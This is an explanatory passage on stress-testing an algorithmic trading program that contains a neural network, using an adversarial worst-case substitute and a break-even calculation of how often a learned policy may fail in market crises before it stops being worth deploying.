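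A tester can replace the network with an adversary that picks the most harmful of the three adjustments every second. If the program stays within its limits in a simulated crash against that adversary, it will also stay within them in the same crash with any network. Retraining the network therefore affects the program's profit but doesn't invalidate the crash test.

Suppose the example policy earns $1 million a year more than this program. If a failure in a crisis costs $10.5 million more than the simple program would lose, and crises come four times a decade, the policy is worth having only if its chance of failing in a crisis is below

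$1 million / (0.4 × $10.5 million) = 24%

If the algorithm gets through four crises without failing, its chance of failing in a crisis could still be as high as 53%. It would take 11 such crises, or about 27 years of data, to bring that upper bound below 24%. A smaller position limit doesn't change the 24% threshold if it reduces profits and losses in the same proportion.

If the policy earned $20,000 a day more than the simple program, or $5 million a year, it would be worth having on average even if it failed in every crisis, provided the firm could survive the losses. The profit gap is easier to estimate than the chance of failure, because the desk can run both programs on the same ordinary days.

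This calculation counts only the firm's money. If tests show that the policy sells into thin markets fast enough to deepen a crash, and the desk can't stop it, the risk manager should refuse to deploy it, however much it earns.
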